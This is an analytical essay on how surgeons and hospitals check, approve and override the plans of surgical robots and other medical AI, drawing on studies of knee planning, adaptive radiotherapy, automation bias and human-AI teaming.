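A surgeon can check a plan only by comparing it with something else. For a knee replacement, the display might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | What it shows | What the surgeon compares it with |
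|---|---|---|
| Target | The implant and cuts, drawn on this patient's scan, with the side of the body | The consent form, the X-ray and the leg on the table |
| Margins | The depth of each cut and the largest error the plan tolerates | The robot's test results |
| Structures to avoid | The ligaments and the artery behind the knee, with the cutter's closest distance to each | The scan |
| Predicted result | The leg's alignment and the gaps between the bones | The examination of the ligaments |
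| Confidence | How far off the software has been in similar patients | The hospital's own records |
| Rejected alternatives | The next best plan and why the software ranked it lower | The surgeon's own preference |

The predicted result and the confidence need to apply to the individual patient, because a planner with a good average can still produce bad plans. *Software-based concordance analysis of a predictive surgical planning model* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned planner on the records of 209 knees. Surgeons want the right gap between the bones on both sides of the knee, with the leg straight and bent, so each knee has four gaps. The planner's average error was about 1 mm, and 78% of the gaps were within 1 mm of the target. But all four gaps were that close in only 43% of the knees, and 16% had at least one gap more than 2 mm off, the worst being 7 mm too tight.

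The planner also did worse in men, with 67% of gaps within 1 mm compared with 82% in women. A surgeon reviewing a man's plan should see the figure for men. The robot's software calculated these gaps and nobody measured them in the patients, so the true errors could be larger.

Software can flag some bad plans before the surgeon sees them. One of Hu and colleagues' plans contained a cut 11.5 mm deep, over the study's 10 mm limit for review, and five contained negative cut depths, which at best mean the cutter would miss the bone there. Surgeons can correct many of the other errors. For 45 of the planner's 55 worst gaps, the plan that surgeons had approved for the same patient was within 2 mm of the target.

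### How often surgeons change knee plans

The best figures on checking plans come from patient-specific guides, disposable blocks that fit one patient's bones and show the surgeon where to cut. The manufacturer drafts a plan, and the surgeon corrects and approves it before the manufacturer makes the guides. *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which surgeons changed 91% of 45 such plans, and another in which the corrections took eight minutes on average.

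How often a plan changes depends heavily on who checks it. In *High intra- and inter-observer reliability of planning implant size* (2020), Schoenmakers, Theeuwen and colleagues gave four experienced surgeons the same 40 plans three times within two weeks, in a different order each time. The table shows the share of plans in which each surgeon changed a given setting.

| | Depth of the tibial cut | Size of the tibial implant | Size of the femoral implant |
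|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon 1 | 90% | 32.5% | 20% |
| Surgeon 2 | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Surgeon 3 | 2.5% | 17.5% | 35% |
| Surgeon 4 | 47.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |

The plans were identical, so the differences came entirely from the surgeons. Even the same surgeon could be inconsistent, and in nine of the 40 knees, surgeon 1's own versions of the tibial cut differed by 2 mm. Surgeon 3 was the most consistent, but partly because this surgeon left some plans unchanged all three times.

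Corrections seem to make plans more realistic. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study in which the corrected plans predicted implant size in more than 90% of cases, compared with about 80% for the manufacturer's drafts. But a surgeon who has already chosen a size may be more inclined to fit it.

Lambrechts and colleagues then tried to reduce the number of corrections. They collected 5,409 plans from 39 surgeons and trained separate models to predict what each surgeon would want. The manufacturer's drafts needed an average of 7.13 corrections to match the plan the surgeon had approved, and the AI's plans needed 3.76. Each step of 0.5 mm, 0.5° or one implant size counted as a correction, so moving a cut by 2 mm counted as four.

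That would save surgeons time, but it doesn't show that the plans are better for patients. The models learned each surgeon's habits, including any bad ones, and surgeons are likely to approve plans that resemble their own. The two lead authors work for Materialise, which makes planning software.

A committee should also ask who drafts an "automatic" plan. *Intra- and inter-operator reliability of three-dimensional preoperative planning in total knee arthroplasty* tested Think Surgical's planning software. In that study, a company employee outlined the bones, chose the implant sizes and positioned the implants before the surgeons saw the cases.

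### Daily approval in radiotherapy

In adaptive radiotherapy, a doctor approves a plan at every treatment session because the bladder, bowel and uterus move from day to day. Varian's Ethos system scans the patient and outlines the organs, and a doctor corrects the outlines. The software then offers the original plan, recalculated for that day's anatomy, and a new plan adapted to that anatomy. The doctor picks one, and staff scan the patient again before treatment.

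Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Moderately Hypofractionated Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Cervical Cancer*, report 510 sessions in 30 patients. The doctors chose the adapted plan in 99.4% of sessions. They rejected it three times, once because the patient's bowel wasn't properly prepared, once because the plan didn't cover the target well enough, and once because organs had moved and would have received too much radiation. The average time from the first scan to the choice of plan was 17 minutes and 20 seconds.

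Other hospitals report similar rates. *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) puts the usual figure at 90–95%. The rate is high partly because the original plan is often poor. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the original plan gave too little coverage around the uterus in 363 of the 510 sessions, while the adapted plan did so in 21.

Most of the useful checking happens earlier, when the doctor corrects the outlines. Byrne, Archibald-Heeren and colleagues found that 11% of the AI's outlines needed no change (*Varian ethos online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer*, 2021). *Review of cone beam computed tomography based online adaptive radiotherapy* adds that another 81% needed only minor edits, so about 8% needed larger ones.

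The errors are concentrated in certain structures. In *Clinical feasibility of Ethos auto-segmentation for adaptive whole-breast cancer treatment*, 98.6% of the AI's organ outlines needed little or no correction, but 22.2% of the outlines of the area due for an extra dose were unusable or needed major correction. *Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical cancer* found that the centre of the uterus in uncorrected outlines was, on average, 17 mm from its position in corrected ones. Zeng and colleagues treat a margin of only 10 mm around the uterus, so an uncorrected outline could easily leave part of the uterus outside the treated area.

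Surgical teams could copy this by having the surgeon approve the robot's outline of the anatomy before it makes a plan, because a plan built on a wrong outline may still look fine. But a bad plan matters more in surgery than in radiotherapy, where one day's bad plan affects one of the 17 sessions in Zeng and colleagues' schedule.

### Good plans or weak checking

If a surgeon rarely changes the robot's plans, the plans may be good, or the surgeon may not be checking them properly. Suppose a surgeon changes 2% of plans, and only to correct important errors. If 2% of the plans contain such an error, the surgeon is catching all of them. But if 20% contain one, the surgeon is catching only a tenth of them, and 18% of patients are getting a bad plan. Frequent changes don't prove that the surgeon is checking well either, since surgeons also change sound plans to suit their preferences.

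Surgeons may check the robot's plan poorly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice despite evidence against it from failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A surgeon might approve a cut that is visibly too deep, or overlook an unusual artery because the software didn't mark it.

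*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

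Newer experiments also find automation bias, but its size varies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 trainee doctors on written breast-imaging cases and found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among the more senior trainees. With so few participants, the size of that difference is very uncertain.

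Warnings and explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and that people defer to the machine more when its output is harder to verify. Showing a surgeon the distance from the cutter to the artery is therefore more useful than providing a paragraph about why the plan is safe.

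Doctors don't always copy the machine, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't. But that trial didn't deliberately give doctors wrong advice. All of this evidence concerns diagnosis, so we don't know how often surgeons would approve a wrong surgical plan.

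A hospital can test whether surgeons catch errors in the robot's plans by putting known errors into some plans from past patients and asking surgeons to review the whole set as usual. The errors should be ones that would matter, such as the wrong leg, another patient's scan, a cut 3 mm too deep or an artery missing from the outline. The surgeons should know about the test, but not which plans contain errors. The test has to run on software that isn't connected to the robot, so that no altered plan can reach a patient.

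If a surgeon finds nine of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is about 45%. If the same surgeon corrects important errors in 2% of real plans, then about 4.4% of plans (2 ÷ 0.45) contain one, and about 2.4% of patients get a plan with an important error nobody caught. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the surgeon finds all 20, we can be 95% confident that the detection rate is at least 86%.

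The test should also include many sound plans, both to count how often surgeons change a plan unnecessarily and because people may look harder when they expect many errors. If one plan in 20 contains an error, a test with 20 errors requires 400 reviews, which would take about 53 hours at eight minutes each. A department could divide the reviews among its surgeons, but it would then learn less about each one. Using a higher share of errors would save time but would probably overstate how well the surgeons catch them in practice.

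### Four ways to arrange the check

In the simplest arrangement, the robot offers one plan, which the surgeon edits or approves. This is quick, and it is reasonable where surgeons agree on the goal and can easily compare the plan with the patient. But it exposes the surgeon most to automation bias, because the surgeon starts from the machine's answer.

Offering several plans helps when the surgeon has a real choice to make. A knee robot, for example, could show one plan for a straight leg and another that restores the patient's earlier alignment. But plans from the same software can share a mistake. Both Ethos plans rely on the same outlines, so comparing them won't reveal that an outline is wrong. And when doctors pick the same option 99% of the time, choosing isn't very different from approving a single plan.

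The surgeon can instead plan first and then look at the robot's version. This gives the surgeon an independent opinion to defend and makes any large difference between the plans easy to notice. Participants in the X-ray experiment worked in this order, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy much less than it reduced the mammogram readers' accuracy, although the two studies differ in too many ways to credit the order alone. Planning first takes extra time, which cancels much of the benefit of automatic planning. The surgeon could avoid most of that extra time by writing down only the implant size, the depth of the main cuts and the intended alignment.

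A second program can check every plan to the same standard. In *Solution for the hot spots in adaptive radiotherapy planning for cervical cancer*, separate software verifies the radiation dose in both Ethos plans before the doctor chooses between them. This can catch a calculation error, but it doesn't show that the outlines are right. For a knee, the second program should therefore locate the bones on the scan independently, then check the side, the cut depths and the distance to the artery. Two programs trained on similar patients may still fail on the same unusual patient.

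Nobody seems to have compared the four arrangements in surgery. For an irreversible step, a sensible combination would be to have a second program check every plan and a surgeon write down a few key numbers before seeing the robot's. Giving the surgeon several plans to choose from is worth the extra reading only where surgeons disagree about the goal.

### Changing the plan during the operation

Approval covers the plan that the surgeon saw, so the permission has to specify what happens when the robot replans. This will matter more as robots begin to choose their movements during the operation. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 21 knee replacements to generate cutting commands from live images and tracking data. It succeeded in 86% of the cuts on average over seven bench trials. The software has a useful safeguard that blocks any cutting command until the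 tool is correctly aligned, but this check doesn't establish that a surgeon has approved the cut.

The robot can reasonably make changes on its own if they affect how it carries out the plan but not the result. For example, it may slow down, take its passes in a different order, or follow a bone that has moved slightly. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for their proposed endoscopy assistant.

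Any change to the result needs new approval. This includes a different cut depth, angle or implant, and any new match between the bone and the scan. The robot should stop in a safe position while it waits, and the screen should show the old and new plans together, with the differences marked.

The delegation should end when the plan's assumptions no longer hold, or when the new plan would fall outside the operating envelope. Zeng and colleagues have a comparable rule in radiotherapy. If the second scan shows that organs have moved too far, staff can't treat the patient on the approved plan and have to repeat the whole process, which happened in about 1% of their sessions.

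Movement limits have to be measured from the last approved position, not from the robot's latest adjustment. Otherwise, five 0.4 mm shifts could move a cut by 2 mm without any single shift exceeding a 1 mm limit.

The following limits are illustrative and apply to milling the tibia with a robot that can track the bone, under an approved plan that removes 9 mm. Hu and colleagues also used thresholds of 1 mm and 10 mm, but they note that nobody has validated a clinical limit for errors in the gaps.

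| | Robot continues alone | Robot stops until the surgeon approves again | Delegation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total movement of the bone since the last approval | Up to 1 mm | Over 1 mm and up to 3 mm, after a new registration | Over 3 mm |
| Error at the independent check points | Up to 1 mm | Over 1 mm, after a new registration | Still over 1 mm after the new registration |
| Depth of the cut | 9 mm, as approved | Any other depth up to 10 mm | Over 10 mm |
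| Cutter's closest planned distance to the artery | 8 mm or more | At least 5 mm but under 8 mm | Under 5 mm |

Suppose the bone moves 0.6 mm during milling. The robot follows it and records the change. The bone then moves another 0.7 mm in the same direction, for a total of 1.3 mm, so the robot stops and withdraws the cutter. The surgeon repeats the registration, finds the check points within 0.5 mm and approves the plan again.

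After the cut, the surgeon finds the knee 1 mm too tight and asks for a depth of 10 mm. The software recalculates all four gaps, because a deeper tibial cut loosens the knee both when it is straight and when it is bent. The surgeon approves the new plan and the robot removes the extra millimetre. If the knee is still too tight, the robot can't go deeper under this delegation, so the surgeon has to release a ligament or finish the cut with the conventional guides.

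## When the robot knows more than the surgeon

In the knee example, the surgeon could change the robot's plan but couldn't make it cut deeper than 10 mm. Few surgeons would object to a limit that guards against slips. It is harder to accept that a surgeon should defer to the robot when they disagree about the same tissue, such as which tube is the cystic duct. But if the robot makes fewer mistakes at that step than the surgeon, letting the surgeon overrule it may harm more patients than it protects.

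### Four kinds of superior knowledge

A robot may have finer senses than the surgeon. STAR's cameras, for example, follow fluorescent markers as the bowel moves. Software can also get more out of a scan. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* pooled eight studies in which software and clinicians assessed the same patients, trying to distinguish the cancer from pancreatitis, an inflammation that can look much like it. The software detected 88% of the cancers, compared with 77% for the clinicians, and raised fewer false alarms. Such an advantage is limited to what the sensor measures. The TSolution One can follow a bone's position but can't distinguish bone from ligament.

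A robot may also have learned from more cases than any surgeon will ever see. The knee-planning models of Lambrechts and colleagues, for example, were trained on thousands of plans. But the number of different patients is what matters, and SRT-H's thousands of demonstrations came from only a few dozen pig gallbladders.

Steadier execution is the best-demonstrated advantage of surgical robots. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than surgeons did, and Robodoc set hip stems straighter. These results show skill at carrying out decisions, which doesn't justify letting the robot make them.

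The strongest reason to give a robot authority would be that it could predict better than the surgeon which plan would leave the patient walking without pain, since it would then be better at choosing the plan. To learn this, its software would need records linking each plan to the patient's condition months or years later. Hu and colleagues' knee planner aims for the right gaps between the bones, which is not the same as predicting pain or movement. No one seems to have shown yet that a surgical robot predicts patients' results better than surgeons do.

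### What the surgeon may know alone

The surgeon may know what the patient wants. A man about to have prostate surgery may care more about preserving ejaculation than about the strongest possible flow of urine, and the best outline for the waterjet depends on that. The surgeon may also know about past radiotherapy that left the tissue fragile. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiology, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out that full automation may not be best when people have contextual information that the AI lacks.

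However, staff can type much of this into the machine, and software may even be better at collecting it. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who advocate AI that works without a doctor. They cite a study in which Google's medical chatbot AMIE questioned actors playing patients. Expert physicians rated 68% of its medication histories favourably, compared with 45% of those that physicians took. That weakens the claim that only a doctor can take a good history. The patient still chooses the goal, because what a patient wants isn't an error that a better-informed machine can correct.

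Preparing a robot for events absent from its training data is harder. Khanna and colleagues mention findings that change the scope of an operation and anatomy altered by earlier procedures. They also doubt that AI can reproduce a surgeon's unspoken skill, citing Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can put into words. This argument looks weak, because SRT-H learned to grasp and clip from recordings without anyone spelling out how. The rarity of some events is a better reason for doubt, although most surgeons have little experience of them either and have to rely on their general knowledge of anatomy and disease.

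A surgeon who overrules the robot because it lacks some information should be able to say what that information is, such as that the patient had radiotherapy in 2011. A surgeon who only feels that the plan looks wrong may also be right, but has the same evidence as the robot, so the decision should depend on which of them has the better record.

### Proving that the robot is better at one step

In a fair comparison, the robot and the surgeons get the same cases. The judges don't know who produced each result, and they assess patient outcomes as well as the work itself. The report also states which surgeons the robot had to beat.

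The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes a test that meets several of these conditions. MIRA, a diagnostic system developed partly at two German universities, worked through the same 311 emergency cases as two groups of doctors. It diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and residents. Specialists who didn't know the source of each recommendation also checked whether it was safe. But the cases came from old records, with another AI agent playing the patient, so the test couldn't show whether patients would have recovered better.

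A hospital could use a similar test to compare how well the robot and a surgeon identify the cystic duct. It would show them the same 300 recordings, each ending just before the first clip, and ask each to mark the duct. A panel that had seen the rest of each operation and the patient's later records would judge the marks without knowing who made them. The results might look like this.

| | Surgeon right | Surgeon wrong |
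|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 270 | 18 |
| Robot wrong | 6 | 6 |

In this invented example, the robot is wrong in 4% of cases and the surgeon in 8%. Only the 24 cases in which one was right and the other wrong help show who is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. The studies of pancreatic scans used the same patients for both sides but reported no paired test of this kind, which is one reason to treat their result with caution.

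Physical steps need a different study design, because a surgeon and a robot can't both mill the same bone. The hospital has to assign patients to the robot or the surgeon at random, as Honl and colleagues did, and then have someone who doesn't know the assignment measure the results.

Evidence about patients' outcomes is scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and found that most measured short-term task performance rather than patients' outcomes. Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, found no study of how full or partial autonomy affected outcomes. Their search concentrated on keyhole surgery and so missed the trials of bone-milling robots, but such studies were indeed lacking for soft-tissue surgery.

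Whether an AI outperforms clinicians can depend on which clinicians it is compared with. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a keynote that described a study in which an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of 227 radiologists on one measure and more accurately than 90% on another. About 50 radiologists still beat it on the first measure. A committee told only that the model "outperforms radiologists" would not learn whether it outperforms those in its own hospital.

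Suppose that surgeons who rarely do a step get it wrong 5% of the time, average surgeons 3% and the best 1%. A robot with an error rate of 4% does better than surgeons who rarely do it. At 2%, it also beats average surgeons but makes twice as many mistakes as the best. For a given patient, the right comparison is with the surgeon who would otherwise operate, or a better one if the patient can reasonably travel.

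One surgeon's error rate is hard to measure, particularly if the surgeon seldom operates. One mistake in 20 operations is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%, so a hospital would usually have to group its surgeons by how often they do the operation. Surgeons who seldom do it have the most to gain from a good robot, but they are probably also the least able to tell when the robot is wrong.

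### When a right to override helps

Let p be the chance that the robot is wrong. When it is wrong, the surgeon overrides it correctly with probability d, which avoids harm H. When it is right, the surgeon overrides it anyway with probability f, which causes harm G. Per case, overrides avoid an average harm of p·d·H and cause an average harm of (1 − p)·f·G. The right to override therefore helps if

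p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·G,

which is the same as H/G > ((1 − p)/p) × (f/d).

In the table, the surgeon catches 60% of the robot's errors (d = 0.6) and interferes with 5% of its correct actions (f = 0.05).

| Robot's error rate (p) | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the surgeon corrects | Correct actions the surgeon overrides | Override helps if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 G |
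| 5% | 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 1.58 G |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 8.25 G |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 83.25 G |

The surgeon is equally skilled in every row. As the robot improves, it makes fewer errors for the surgeon to correct, but the number of needless overrides hardly changes. At an error rate of 1%, about 89% of the surgeon's overrides are mistakes. The right to override can still be worth keeping if each correction prevents a catastrophe and each needless override wastes a few minutes.

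The case for letting the surgeon override the robot is weaker when the task is identifying the bile duct, because overruling a correct robot can cause the same injury that a correct override prevents. If H equals G, the override helps only when the robot is wrong in more than about 7.7% of cases. In the invented test of 300 recordings, a surgeon who always insisted on their own mark would rescue 6 patients and injure 18, so H would have to exceed 3G for the override to help.

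There are no good measurements of d and f for surgeons, but there are some from diagnosis. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The pooled odds ratios imply that people who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one roughly one time in six, and that people who started with the wrong answer kept it despite correct advice about two times in three.

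Those habits would make the table's values plausible. If a surgeon's first answer is right in 70% of the cases where the robot is wrong, and the surgeon sticks to it five times in six, d is about 0.6. If the surgeon at first disagrees with a correct robot in 8% of cases, and sticks to that answer in two-thirds of them, f is about 0.05. But the simulated AI was right only about 80% of the time, so the participants had good reason to stick to their own answers. They might defer more to a robot that was right 99% of the time.

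An average error rate can also hide which patients an override is most useful for. Suppose the robot's overall error rate is 1%, but half of its errors occur in the 5% of patients with heavy scarring. Its error rate is then 10% in those patients, and H need only exceed 0.75 G. In everyone else the error rate is about 0.5%, and H must exceed almost 16 G. A committee could let the surgeon overrule the robot freely in patients with heavy scarring and ask for more justification in others.

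Supervision only works if the surgeon can still spot the robot's errors in difficult patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested 228 physicians with an AI that gave good advice overall but did worse in complex cases. Physicians often did poorly in those cases too. If the same anatomy confuses both the robot and the surgeon, the surgeon will be less likely to catch errors in the cases where the robot is more likely to make them.

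Reducing needless overrides may be better than abolishing the right to override. Suppose the surgeon must get a colleague's agreement before overruling the robot, and this cuts f from 0.05 to 0.01 and d from 0.6 to 0.5. At an error rate of 1%, H then has to exceed only about 2 G instead of 8.25 G. Asking a colleague takes time, so the rule suits decisions made before clipping better than those made during a bleed.

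### Stopping the robot and redirecting it

A surgeon can override the robot by stopping it or by redirecting it, and the two usually differ in how much they harm the patient if the robot was right. If the surgeon stops a correct robot before it clips the duct, the patient spends a few more minutes under anaesthetic. If the surgeon redirects it to another tube, it may clip the main bile duct.

Suppose a bile duct injury counts as 100 units of harm and a needless pause as 1. A correct stop then prevents 100 times as much harm as a mistaken stop causes, so the surgeon's right to stop the robot passes the test even if the robot is wrong only once in 1,000 cases. A mistaken redirection causes about as much harm as a correct one prevents, so the right to redirect the robot fails the test once its error rate drops below about 7.7%. As the robot improves, the surgeon should therefore lose the right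 to redirect it long before losing the right to stop it.

Redirection has a further problem when the robot adjusts its plan to what the surgeon tells it. The title of Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, indicates that a clinician's input can make an AI's advice better or worse. A surgeon who enters the wrong landmark could spoil a correct plan.

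One objection is that stopping doesn't correct anything, since somebody still has to finish the step. If the surgeon stops the robot and immediately clips the other tube by hand, the stop carries all the risks of a redirection. A stop stays low-risk only if the next move is to get more evidence, and the permission should state this condition. The surgeon could, for example, clear more tissue, ask a colleague or take an X-ray with dye in the bile ducts.

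In some steps, stopping is itself dangerous. The examples below are illustrative, and an engineer and a surgeon would have to work out the details for a particular robot.

| Step | Danger of freezing or letting go | What the stop command should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing on a bleeding vessel | The bleeding starts again if the robot lets go | Keep pressing and stop all other movement |
| Closing a clip on an artery | A half-closed clip can slip or tear the artery | Finish closing it, or hold still until the surgeon has the instrument |
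| Sewing a blood vessel | A needle held still in a moving wall can tear it | Back the needle out along its path |
| Removing a kidney tumour with the artery clamped | The kidney has no blood supply while everyone waits | Withdraw the cutter and show how long the clamp has been on |

In some steps, a needless stop can do almost as much harm as a correct one prevents. The surgeon's last low-risk chance to stop comes before such a step begins, so the robot should pause there and wait for a clear instruction to continue. Once the step is under way, the robot must respond to a stop command with a rehearsed movement to a safe position. If no safe position exists, as may be true halfway through a cut across an artery, finishing the movement may be the least harmful choice.

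### Do humans and machines do better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. These figures are Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference divided by the usual spread of scores.

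The combination beat both humans alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when humans were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with different tasks that used the same experimental design. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the human made the final decision.

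The debridement and suturing robots fit the favourable half of this pattern because they still made many mistakes by themselves, and a little human help greatly improved their results. We should not expect the same gain from supervising a robot that has become better than its supervisor.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 run covered 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of humans alone or AI alone (by 0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Gains were larger when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this division may not have caused the difference. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

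Medical studies mostly agree that AI improves doctors' performance. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians who reviewed an AI's suggestions raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70%. On specialist cases, adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. The physicians made very few harmful changes, and one rightly refused to start a thyroid drug before a test confirmed the diagnosis. This is good evidence that a doctor can filter an AI's advice, but it doesn't show that the doctor and the AI together did better than the AI would have done alone.

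Trials that compare doctors using AI with AI alone are less encouraging for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but not clearly higher than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues then tested more collaborative arrangements, in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion (an early version of the trial appeared in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Both arrangements helped the doctors, but neither was shown to beat the AI alone.

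HIFA's *Generative AI and the clinical encounter* reproduces the abstract of a review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, which also found that teams rarely achieved full complementarity. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that, in the same review, clinicians did better when they considered the case and the AI's output together than one after the other. This counts somewhat against having the surgeon plan first. Perhaps forming an opinion first helps clinicians resist bad advice but also makes good advice easier to dismiss.

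Doctors often dismiss good advice. In the study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve average performance because the radiologists gave its output too little weight. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with the wrong diagnosis corrected it after seeing the AI's advice in only 35% to 47% of cases. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a trial with 101 physicians, some participants never used the AI available to them. Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem, and a hospital that trains its surgeons only to distrust the robot may make f worse.

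analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which combining human experts with AI models gave the most accurate diagnoses because people and machines make different mistakes. The research pooled several opinions rather than letting one doctor overrule a machine, so it suggests that human input is valuable but that a final veto may be a poor way to use it.

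People might also learn to use the veto better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right. The AI's explanations were associated with better teamwork when people got this feedback and worse teamwork when they didn't. Surgeons seldom find out whether an override was right, because nobody sees what the robot would have done. A hospital could save the robot's rejected plan and compare it later with the scan or the pathologist's report.

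All of these medical studies concern diagnosis or treatment decisions. None tests a surgeon who can overrule a robot during an operation, when time is short and a change of mind may come too late. The models in the older studies are also well out of date. Newer ones are more likely to be better than the doctor, which is when adding a human worked worst.

### Who should have the final say

In 2017 Yang and colleagues asked whether people should trust fully autonomous medical robots if they prove superior to humans, and left the question open. The American Medical Association says physicians must stay in charge. Its August 2026 framework lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as the physician's lasting duties, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The American College of Physicians would limit AI to a supportive role. In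 surgery, Battaglia and colleagues want robots that understand and assist the surgeon, which they think could work better than automation alone.

The best argument for this view is that a robot demonstrates its skill on one step, under test conditions, while the surgeon is responsible for the whole patient. A robot that identifies ducts better than anyone may still fail to detect that the patient is becoming unstable and that the operation should end. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji adds that medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason to be careful about claims that AI gives better care. In the German hip trial, for example, the robot was more accurate, but its patients fared worse.

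John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, made a weaker argument to Axios when he asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. People's reluctance matters for consent, but it doesn't show which choice gives the better result. Wachter, who also wants to keep doctors involved, concedes that they "may sometimes get in the way" when AI has the facts right. He stresses the other things physicians offer patients, but a surgeon can provide most of those without having the right to redirect the cutter.

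Emanuel and Baker-Butler, with Vinod and Neal Khosla, took the opposite position in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. The article's opening, given in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that where AI is consistently better than people, a human who stays to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises the evidence, including median diagnostic reasoning scores of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. In their reply to Wachter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite 461 real visits in which an AI questioned the patients before the physicians saw them. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations, yet their own were worse. On this view, a doctor who insists on a veto is putting professional pride ahead of the patient. Emanuel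 told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that resisting the change also delays decisions about how to use AI and pay for it.

The logic is sound, and the override inequality leads to the same conclusion when p is small and G is close to H. The evidence is less secure, since nearly all of it comes from written cases and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The paper sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 is also old. It limits its claim to five cognitive tasks, such as diagnosis and prescribing, and leaves physical procedures with clinicians. Anyone who applies its conclusion to a surgical robot still has to prove that the robot is consistently better at the step in question.

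Surgeons who don't understand a robot's choice can still tell the patient what the robot will do, how often it has been right in similar patients, what happens when it is wrong and what the alternatives are. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Critics of deference, who object that surgeons can't explain a choice they don't understand, have a stronger case when a surgeon needs to check whether the robot took account of something unusual, such as an earlier operation. For that, the robot should list the information it used, which is easier to check than a general explanation of its reasoning. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews in which clinicians called the ability to understand and override a system non-negotiable. A hospital can use this to judge what its staff will accept,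 but it isn't evidence that patients do better.

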